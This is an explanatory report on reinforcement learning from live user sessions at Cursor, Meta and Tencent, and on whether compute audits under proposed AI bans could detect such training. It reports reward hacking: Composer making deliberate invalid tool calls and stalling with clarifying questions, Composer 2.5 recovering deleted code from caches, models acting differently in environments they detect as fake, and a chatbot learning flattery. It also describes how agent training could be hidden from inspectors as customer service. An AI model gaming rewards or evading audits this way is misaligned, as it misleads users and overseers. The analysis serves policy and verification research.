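# Training AI agents on live user sessions, and whether compute audits can detect it

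## Reinforcement learning for agents and the auditing of compute

A language-model agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. At each step, a large language model chooses an action, and a surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model. A coding agent, for example, reads, changes and runs a company's source code. Developers turn text-predicting models into agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make well-graded behaviour more likely.

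Developers usually run this training on practice tasks they have built or bought. They can also run it on sessions with paying customers, as Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, already does. A session is one continuous stretch of use, including the user's requests, the model's outputs and actions, and the responses to them. Training on customer sessions matters to regulators because some recent proposals would allow AI tools but forbid or tightly restrict autonomous general agents. Enforcing such rules would require checking that no developer was secretly training these agents, and much of the research on how to check relies on measuring how much computing power developers use and what they use it for.

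### The training loop

One example of a coding task is to repair a function that misreads dates. The function is in a repository, the folder that holds a program's source code, and it causes two of the repository's twenty automatic tests to fail.

The loop begins when the model receives a request and attempts it by generating tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Some of these tokens are explanations for a human reader, and others form commands to open a file, replace lines or run tests. The output of each command is added to the model's input before the model chooses its next step. The model stops after perhaps thirty rounds. The whole attempt is called an episode, and the tokens and actions the model generated during it are called the rollout.

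*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes this kind of training from the older training of chatbots. In training on human preferences, an episode has one step, in which the model answers a prompt. In agentic reinforcement learning, an episode has many steps, the model's actions can change the state of its environment, and the model observes only part of that state. For example, the agent repairing the date function may have opened only four of four hundred files.

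The episode then receives a numerical reward. The simplest choice is 1 if all twenty tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues' scheme also allows smaller rewards for progress, so a developer might award 0.2 when one of the two failing tests starts to pass. If no test can determine whether the work was good, a second model can read the episode and score it. The goal of training is to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

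The update uses the scores to change the model's weights. REINFORCE, an early algorithm on which later ones build, calculates the small weight change that would have made each action in the rollout more probable. It then multiplies that change by the reward minus a baseline. If the model attempts the date task eight times and succeeds three times, its average score is 0.375. With that average as the baseline, each success gets a multiplier of +0.625 and each failure one of −0.375, so the actions in the successful rollouts become more probable and those in the failures less so. When the only reward comes at the end, the calculation can't show which of the thirty steps helped. Useful steps appear more often among the successes, but it takes many episodes for the noise to average out. Zhang and colleagues list high variance and inefficient use of data among the algorithm's drawbacks.

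The loop then repeats with the changed model. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action, and they call episodes on-policy when the current version of the model generated them. PPO and GRPO, two popular successors of REINFORCE, learn from on-policy data. Old episodes therefore become less useful as the weights change, and the developer constantly needs new ones.

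### Who pays for the attempts

The developer usually produces that supply in simulated environments. For the date task, an environment would consist of an isolated copy of the repository, a written instruction, tests that the model cannot edit, and a way to reset everything between attempts. The developer's own chips then generate the rollouts. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks make 80,000 episodes, and the developer sells none of their output. It pays for the engineers who build the environments, the machines that run them, and every token in every rollout, and then for the scoring and the update.

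Live sessions remove most of those costs. The customer supplies the repository and the request, reacts to the result, and pays for the tokens, so the developer pays only for the scoring and the update. The developer would have generated the same rollout even if it had not planned to train on it. If the model serving the customer is also the version being trained, the episode is on-policy too.

Live user sessions are harder to train on. A customer's request normally gets one attempt, so there are no other results to compare it with, and the request may well come without a test that defines success. An AI developer also has less freedom to let the model experiment when a poor attempt ends up in a customer's working code.

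### Training, inference and compute accounting

AI compute is used for training, which changes a model's weights, and inference, which runs the model with its weights fixed. Both are measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Inference requires a forward pass through the network for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change.

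Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. Generating a rollout uses the same operations as inference, and only the update is training in the narrow sense. When the rollouts come from a simulated environment, an inspector could notice that the chips are producing large numbers of tokens that no customer receives. Rollouts from live sessions lack this sign because the tokens go to customers.

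Compute accounting means checking that the work a site has declared explains its total chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments might use it on one another. Inspectors first locate the chips by visiting data centres or using location-reporting mechanisms on the chips. The operator keeps a registry of the work its chips have done. Inspectors test the registry, for instance by re-running some of the declared work, and the operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation to have taken place.

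A hypothetical site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a thirty-day month. Its operator declares 5.5 million for serving customers, 1.2 million for permitted training and 0.3 million for idle time and repairs. The remaining 0.2 million, a little under 3 percent of the total, could be just measurement error. The tolerance is the largest gap that an inspector is willing to attribute to error. If the tolerance is 0.2 million chip-hours, a forbidden run that needs a million cannot fit inside the gap, but a run that needs 50,000 can. The subtraction also depends on accurate labels, because forbidden work that the operator has declared as customer service does not appear in the remainder.

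Scher and Thiergart mainly consider large runs of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They chose to focus on size partly because it can serve as a proxy for risk and partly because it makes the verification problem easier to describe. They acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover inference or the training that follows pre-training. They expect verification to be difficult even for large runs, because it is non-trivial to show that the remaining compute is too small for such a run under most ways of classifying chip activity, and because better algorithms keep reducing the size of the run that inspectors must detect.

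Hardware that reports more about workloads could reduce the uncertainty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much compute a workload used, and perhaps which data and training techniques. The paper treats protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open research problem.

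### Rules that permit tools and restrict agents

A tools-only rule permits narrow or non-autonomous AI systems and forbids training autonomous general agents. Aguirre (2025) makes a detailed proposal of this kind in *Keep the Future Human*. He sees the most acute danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues for building "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, matches experts at a single task. He classifies GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as general but not autonomous.

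The obligations rise with the number of properties. A developer training a system strong in two of them would have to register with a national authority. For a system strong in all three, the developer would need a safety and security plan approved before training and would face strict liability for harms. Aguirre hopes this liability will persuade companies not to build such systems until they can control them. His scheme therefore licenses some of what a pure tools-only rule would prohibit, but it would ban outright any model that exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in inference, until an international agreement lifts the cap.

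Under those two caps, a customer service system could legally be very large. Running continuously at the inference limit, it would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, as many as the largest training run the scheme allows. Aguirre himself calls compute limits a somewhat blunt tool, unlikely to prevent dangerous general systems unless the limits are quite low. Below the caps, the scheme therefore depends heavily on its test for autonomy. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it can perform many-step tasks of real-world relevance without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A developer therefore could not avoid the rule just by offering a capable agent through a chat window.

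Legislators have so far aimed at superintelligence, though their bills also extend to systems closer to present-day agents. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, and it would ban systems with "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI.

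How much existing AI the bill would still allow is open to dispute. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that the bill would ban AI with any one of six traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release attributes such automation to existing models. On that reading, agents already on the market are well past the bill's threshold. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since called for a narrower bill in the next Congress, covering only AI that designs and builds better AI.

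The British counterpart comes closer to regulating rewards directly. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human direction or control. The draft would require ministers to make regulations that prohibit rewarding behaviour that contributes to these skills, in reinforcement learning or any other training. It would also require designated compute suppliers to record who received compute, how much, and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose.

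Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support this one but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt on development towards superintelligence, mainly because of the risk that misaligned systems take over. A halt can still allow application-specific systems such as self-driving cars, but somebody then has to enforce the line between permitted and prohibited systems.

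Inspectors enforcing a tools-only rule would have good reason to look for agentic reinforcement learning, because it can turn a permitted general model into an agent. Zhang and colleagues call reinforcement learning the critical mechanism that turns planning, tool use and memory into robust agentic behaviour. This is the central thesis of a survey devoted to the method, and it probably understates the alternatives. A developer can also train a model to imitate recordings of another agent's work, or write a program that prompts a general model repeatedly. An inspector who found no reinforcement learning therefore could not rule out an agent. Finding it would not prove a violation either, since the rule would presumably still allow preference training for chatbots and reinforcement learning for narrow systems. The backward passes use the same kind of arithmetic in every case, but the episodes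 differ in how many steps they run, what the model can act on, and which behaviour is rewarded.

Suppose a developer's coding assistant asks for the user's approval at every step and so passes as a tool. The developer uses its chips for most of each month to serve customers, and truthfully records that work in the registry as customer service. It also scores the sessions and uses them to train a model to work for longer and longer without approval. Generating training episodes in a simulated environment would take extra computation, but here the customer sessions serve as the episodes and are already in the registry. Only the scoring and the updates are missing from it. The question is whether an inspector can detect training when its largest visible activity is recorded as customer service.

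## How a live session becomes a training episode

Cursor has described how it trained two of its products on customers' sessions. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out requests using files and terminal commands. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's accounts of its live training predate both changes.

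Each cycle starts when Cursor serves its customers a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. The editor records what the model did and how the customers reacted, and software turns the reactions into rewards. The training chips use those rewards to compute new weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint and, if the tests go well, replaces the old one with it for later sessions.

### Tab and the policy gradient

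Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the next change to the code and, if its confidence is high enough, suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer distracting suggestions. Sometimes the code doesn't contain enough information to predict the programmer's next move, and then even a perfect model should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this, a small statistical model with eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the filter's score fell below 15 percent. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself.

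It did so with a policy gradient method, the family to which REINFORCE belongs. Let s be the situation (the code and the position of the cursor), a the model's action, π(a|s) the probability that the model chooses that action, and R(s, a) the reward. For one-step episodes like Tab's, the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward J rises fastest:

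∇J = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each weight, and E for an average over the situations that come up and the actions the model takes in them. To derive the formula, start with the average reward in a given situation, which is the sum of π(a|s) · R(s, a) over all possible actions. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, and ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so the rate of change is also an average over the model's own actions. Cursor can estimate that average from its logs, without knowing how users would have reacted to suggestions they never saw.

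Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive exactly when p is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises reward therefore shows the first suggestion and withholds the second. A developer who preferred a different threshold t could set the reward at 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

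A model with one adjustable weight shows how the update leads to this behaviour. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation the model shows its suggestion with probability q, which is a logistic function of the weight, and that users accept the suggestion with probability p. The theorem then gives a gradient of q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). If users accept 40 percent of these suggestions, the gradient is positive and q rises, whereas at 10 percent it is negative and q falls. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as q does, because a model that rarely shows a suggestion gets little feedback on it. The method therefore works only while the model still varies its behaviour.

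Each verdict carries little information. At an acceptance rate of 30 percent, the average reward for showing a suggestion is only 0.05, while each verdict gives either +0.75 or −0.25. Reducing the standard error of the average to half of that 0.05 takes about 340 verdicts, which Tab has enough traffic to supply.

The average in the theorem is taken over the current model's actions, so the data must be on-policy, and Cursor has to deploy each new version to users before it can compute the next update. This is why fast deployment matters so much to a company that trains on live use. In September 2025, Cursor needed between an hour and a half and two hours to release a checkpoint and gather enough data for another update. At the reported traffic, it receives between 25 and 33 million requests in that time.

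The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain therefore seems to have come almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This was Cursor's aim for Tab, but the figures are not evidence that its suggested code was better.

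Tab would probably count as a tool under a tools-only rule, because it offers one edit at a time and a person approves each one. But Cursor later used the same approach to train an agent.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

One request to Cursor's Composer can lead to dozens of actions before the user responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on live sessions, a method called real-time RL. Jackson and colleagues want live sessions because users are hard to simulate. Engineers can build a good copy of a programmer's computer, but it is much harder to simulate the person directing the agent, and a model that imitates users introduces errors of its own.

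Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint. Software in the editor translates what users do into signals, and Cursor's servers combine these into rewards. Training then adjusts all of the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, Cursor checks for significant regressions on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its engineers' coding sessions. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day. Customers receive them through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

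Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but small updates make it easier to send out new versions this often. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, reports that a single update changes the weights so little that the difference between two versions compresses to a few gigabytes. That figure comes from simulated training, but Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that real-time RL delivers its weights with the same technology.

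Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test that gave some users the old version and others the new one. The rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users, or the number of cycles behind these gains. Because persistent edits and satisfied users are close to what Cursor rewards in training, the test is better evidence that the loop can change the reactions it targets than that it gives customers better software.

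Detecting changes this small takes a lot of traffic. If users had kept half of all edits before an update, a relative gain of 2.28 percent would raise that share to about 51.1 percent. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs roughly 31,000 edits in each group to detect that difference reliably. A developer with few customers could run the same loop but would struggle to tell whether an update had helped.

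### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means that a model earns reward in ways its developer didn't intend. Composer did this at least twice during live training.

Composer acts through tool calls, for example to read a file or run a command. At first Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, though the way training updates probabilities may be enough to explain them. Genuine attempts at hard tasks mostly failed, and each failure made such attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, invalid calls, which were never penalized, gained some of the probability that genuine attempts lost. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data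 as negative examples.

In the other hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so delaying an edit also delayed any penalty for bad code. This hack was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and without intervention the share of sessions with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

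In both cases Composer could avoid a likely penalty by not really attempting the task. Tab's reward is designed to allow the same behavior, since making no suggestion earns 0 and should score better than making one the user is unlikely to accept. But this behavior is a defect in an agent that a user has asked to do a job.

How often a system stops to ask clarifying questions partly determines how autonomous it is, and so whether it is closer to a tool or an agent. Here a reward function unintentionally changed how often the system asked, and another change to the reward function stopped the drift. A developer who wanted a coding assistant to ask for approval less often could presumably also do this by changing the reward function, with no new environments and no change visible to customers except fewer questions.

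Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit any part of the production system, from data collection to the reward logic. But while a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, real users want their work done and are less forgiving. If the reward truly captures what users want, they argue, then a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is doubtful, since it took Cursor's monitoring to expose the excess of questions, and users can easily accept code whose faults only appear months later.

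Models find many hacks in simulated training too. In one kind of practice task for Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor removes a feature from a working program and has the model rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another task, the model decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring agents.

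### What live training gives up

Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulation. For Composer 2, it took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions. Each environment is a separate virtual machine, and one cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of them. Cursor runs a second copy of its production servers so that the tools behave as they would for a customer, but Cassano said the model sometimes detects that an environment is fake and behaves differently in it.

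Live sessions make this machinery unnecessary, but the developer gets only one attempt at each customer's request. When a task can be repeated, the average score across attempts can serve as the baseline, as in the date-repair example. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs inference for Cursor's training, spoke of 16 or 128 attempts at one prompt.

Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. With many attempts at each request, the developer can measure success against that request's own average, so a success gets a multiplier of +0.1 on an easy request and +0.9 on a hard one. With single attempts, the developer may know only the overall average of 0.5, and both successes get +0.5. Much of the update then depends on which requests happened to be easy. The variance of the multiplier rises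 from 0.09 to 0.25, so averaging out the noise takes almost three times as many episodes. A model that estimates the difficulty of each request in advance could remove some of the added variance.

The developers of RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, met this problem when they imitated Tab's loop. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that GRPO no longer applies because it needs a group of answers to the same request. The developers instead used a form of PPO without a critic, the extra model that normally estimates how much reward to expect. Removing the critic increases the variance, so they relied on PPO's limit on the size of each update to keep training stable. On a ten-point scale, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, which scored 6.5.

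That is a large gain for single-attempt training, but the feedback came from another language model, not from programmers. RLinf's developers had modified an editor plug-in to report a suggestion as rejected if the user ignored it for ten seconds or edited something else, but they had too few real users. A model that scores every completion probably gives steadier rewards than people, who may reject a good suggestion because they have changed their minds.

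Live training also forces the developer to wait. In simulation, Cursor generates rollouts and computes updates at the same time. A rollout may then finish after the weights have already changed, so Cursor sends out new weights quickly, even in the middle of a rollout, to keep them from getting too far out of date. Dzhulgakov estimated that the delay might reduce learning by a few percent but keeps all the chips busy. Cassano called real-time RL "pretty inefficient" by comparison. He said it is fully on-policy, so each update has to be very large and the training chips sit idle for long periods.

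Live training updates the model much less often than simulated training. A training step in Composer 2's simulated run took five to fifteen minutes, which allows roughly 100 to 290 steps a day. If each five-hour cycle of live training produces one update, there are fewer than five a day. Cursor could make more updates from the same sessions, but it would then be training on older data. Jackson and colleagues write that the objective is noisy and requires large batches even when the data are fresh. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

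Cassano said that while Cursor was working on Composer 2, it also took some of the chips that served Composer 1.5 when few people were using that model, and used them to speed up the training run. An inspector could in principle notice such a switch, because the chips stop serving customers. Live training doesn't require a switch, because the same chips serve customers and generate the episodes.

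Working with real customers limits how far the model can experiment, and according to Cassano, live training cannot create a model from scratch. People won't give feedback on a model they don't want to use, so Cursor first teaches it reasoning and tool use in simulation, then adds the live stage, which Dzhulgakov called the cherry on top.

This makes it implausible that a developer could secretly train an agent by releasing a raw text predictor and relying on customers' sessions for the rest of the training. The developer would need a product that people already find useful and that already behaves much like an agent. A coding assistant that reads files, proposes commands and waits for approval could well qualify.

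Users give feedback later when tasks are longer. Most of Composer's interactions were still short in March 2026, and users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

Late feedback is hard to combine with a short cycle. Suppose a checkpoint serves customers for five hours. If it takes an hour to learn how a session went, feedback on sessions from the first four hours arrives in time. If it takes four hours, only feedback on sessions from the first hour does, and the developer must either discard the other sessions or train on stale data. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening its cycle while it looked for stable settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it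 again as the tasks grew.

A long session also makes it harder to tell which actions raised or lowered the reward. Composer 2.5's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one mistaken tool call among hundreds has almost no effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore gave feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint there listing the available tools and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next action. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. Cursor used this method in the training run for Composer 2.5 and reports no live trial. But the method needs only one rollout, so it could suit live sessions, which provide only one each.

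### Cursor's later models

Cursor has published no new results from real-time RL since March 2026. After the release of Composer 2, Cassano confirmed that the company was using real-time RL, but the model's technical report describes only simulated RL. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor emphasised harder practice tasks and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In July it released Grok 4.5, the first model that SpaceX's AI unit had trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026).

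The announcements of the Grok models do not mention real-time RL either. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks, and its *Présentation de Grok 4.7* describes a longer run weighted towards problems that take many hours. Product announcements leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence that Cursor has stopped training on live sessions. But moving to tasks that take many hours would slow the feedback, and the gains from Composer 1.5 may not carry over to such work.

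Customer sessions can also influence a model without serving as episodes. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training, Robinson (2026) described two connected loops. In the outer loop, Cursor collects ratings and comments from users, tests which checkpoints they prefer, and uses what it learns to write better evaluations and harder practice tasks. The inner loop trains the model on those tasks. Customer sessions therefore help Cursor decide what the model should learn, but the training episodes still come from simulation.

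Grok 4.5 used sessions more directly. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor and captured how developers and agents work with code and software tools. These records don't have to be recent if the developer uses them for ordinary text prediction, because a model can learn to predict a session whichever model produced it. The developer can store sessions for months and then use them in a single large run, with no reward and no five-hour cycle for an inspector to look for.

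## How rewards are drawn from users and their environments

A developer can train a model to predict the text of stored sessions without scoring them, but reinforcement learning needs a reward. Suppose the agent that repairs the date function is now working in a customer's repository. The reward could come from the customer, who might click a thumbs-up, keep the edit, delete it, or write that the months are now in the wrong order. It could also come from her tests, which pass or fail, or from a judge, a model that reads the record of an episode and scores it. Some of these signals are available in almost every session and others rarely, and a model can improve some of them without doing better work.

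### Ratings

Explicit ratings are easy to interpret but rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1 percent of replies receive one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts had the strongest link with continued use. New users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

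To learn from so few ratings, they trained a reward model that takes a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability of a heart. The training set held a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. A developer can use such a model to score any reply, including one that no customer has seen. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts during live tests.

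Han and colleagues then used the estimate as one of three rewards for a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The chatbot generated four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score. In a live test, the two versions trained for hearts received 9.7 and 28 percent more hearts than the version trained without that reward. At one heart per thousand replies, the larger gain is about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

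Helpfulness and safety scores fell in exchange. The chatbot also started using closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often use a heart to end a conversation. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model scored refusals lower. Filtering its training data hardly helped.

Customers supplied only the prompts and the heart reactions. Meta's own chips generated the answers the chatbot learned from, so this method lacks the compute savings and concealment that live sessions offer.

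### What users do with the output

Users' behaviour provides much more feedback than their ratings do. A programmer accepts or ignores every suggestion an editor shows, which is how Cursor gets enough feedback to train Tab. Companies also log acceptances to see how well a product works, so an inspector who found such logs couldn't infer that anyone was training on them.

Plentiful signals can still be poor rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained predictors for five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. It used only the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-up, and only to select training data. For each prompt from user traffic, a model generated several replies. Meta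 ranked them mainly with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, with the predicted user signals as additional scores, and kept the best reply if its score was high enough.

Nie and colleagues explain why they didn't use the predicted signals as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often give their thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and goodnight wishes are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognising the type of conversation. The predictor also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns, which the latest reply had not caused.

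Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did use a predicted signal as a direct reward. This increased the number of hearts, their main measure of success, but hearts were also the signal they had trained for. Nie and colleagues wanted people to use the product more. Seven of the eight versions they released after the public launch achieved this, with gains of up to 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the chatbots and up to 19.4 percent in how much they used them.

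Recent sessions were useful for training even when they supplied no reward. In one live test, Meta compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Use per active user was 10.6 percent higher for the model trained on the newer prompts.

A user's edits can replace the reward. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model for the Chinese company Tencent on the code that programmers kept. When the editor requests a completion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them, whether the programmer types it or accepts it from the model, until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Echo treats the code that remains as the correct answer to the original request. A larger model trims it to the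 part the programmer needed at that moment, and automatic checks remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to predict the trimmed code through ordinary supervised training.

Programmers in Tencent's cloud division accepted 25.7 percent of suggestions at the start and 35.7 percent five months later, though the rise also reflects improvements to the data pipeline over that period. Among external users, acceptance was 25.01 percent for the old model and 37.55 percent for the new one. The tool's share of all code written in the division rose only from 35.2 to 38.3 percent, so some of the gain in acceptance may come from showing fewer or shorter suggestions, as it did with Tab. Echo's training data do include about one case where the right output is nothing for every ten others.

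The main training set had 50,000 examples, fewer than 2 percent of the requests the tool received in a day. Echo trains a model to predict text from stored sessions and, like other methods of this kind, needs neither on-policy data nor a fast release cycle. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's temporary workaround can enter the training data as the correct answer. They have tested Echo only on single completions and leave multi-step agents for later work.

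### What users write next

A follow-up message can carry more information than a click. If the customer writes that the months are in the wrong order, she shows both that the attempt failed and where. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to update a model's weights from such messages without a reward model or a judge. Like Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5, the method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it.

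Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's reply and o the user's next message. Once o has arrived, the software gives the model x again and adds o as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new reply. The software only calculates how probable each token of the old reply would have been with this extra information. For token yᵢ, the training signal is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

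where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. This quantity, called the advantage, takes the place of the reward minus the baseline in REINFORCE, so a positive value makes the token more probable in future.

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she said YES or NO only. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88. The advantage of "YES" is then log(0.88/0.80), or about +0.1. The model should have stopped there, so suppose the probability of continuing with a comma falls from 0.60 to 0.06. The comma's advantage is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3. The update therefore discourages the unwanted continuation and leaves the answer almost unchanged. A single reward of −1 for the whole reply would also have made the correct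 "YES" less likely.

The instruction to use the message as guidance matters because a model that only guessed which reply had provoked the objection would assign a higher probability to the wordy answer, reversing the sign of the signal.

Self-distillation also suits the single attempts of live sessions, because the model's own probability before the follow-up serves as the baseline.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The conversations came from a subset selected for containing feedback and included about 50,000 follow-up messages. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had written the replies, so the data were off-policy and the training only approximated the method described above. The table shows results for two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

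| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

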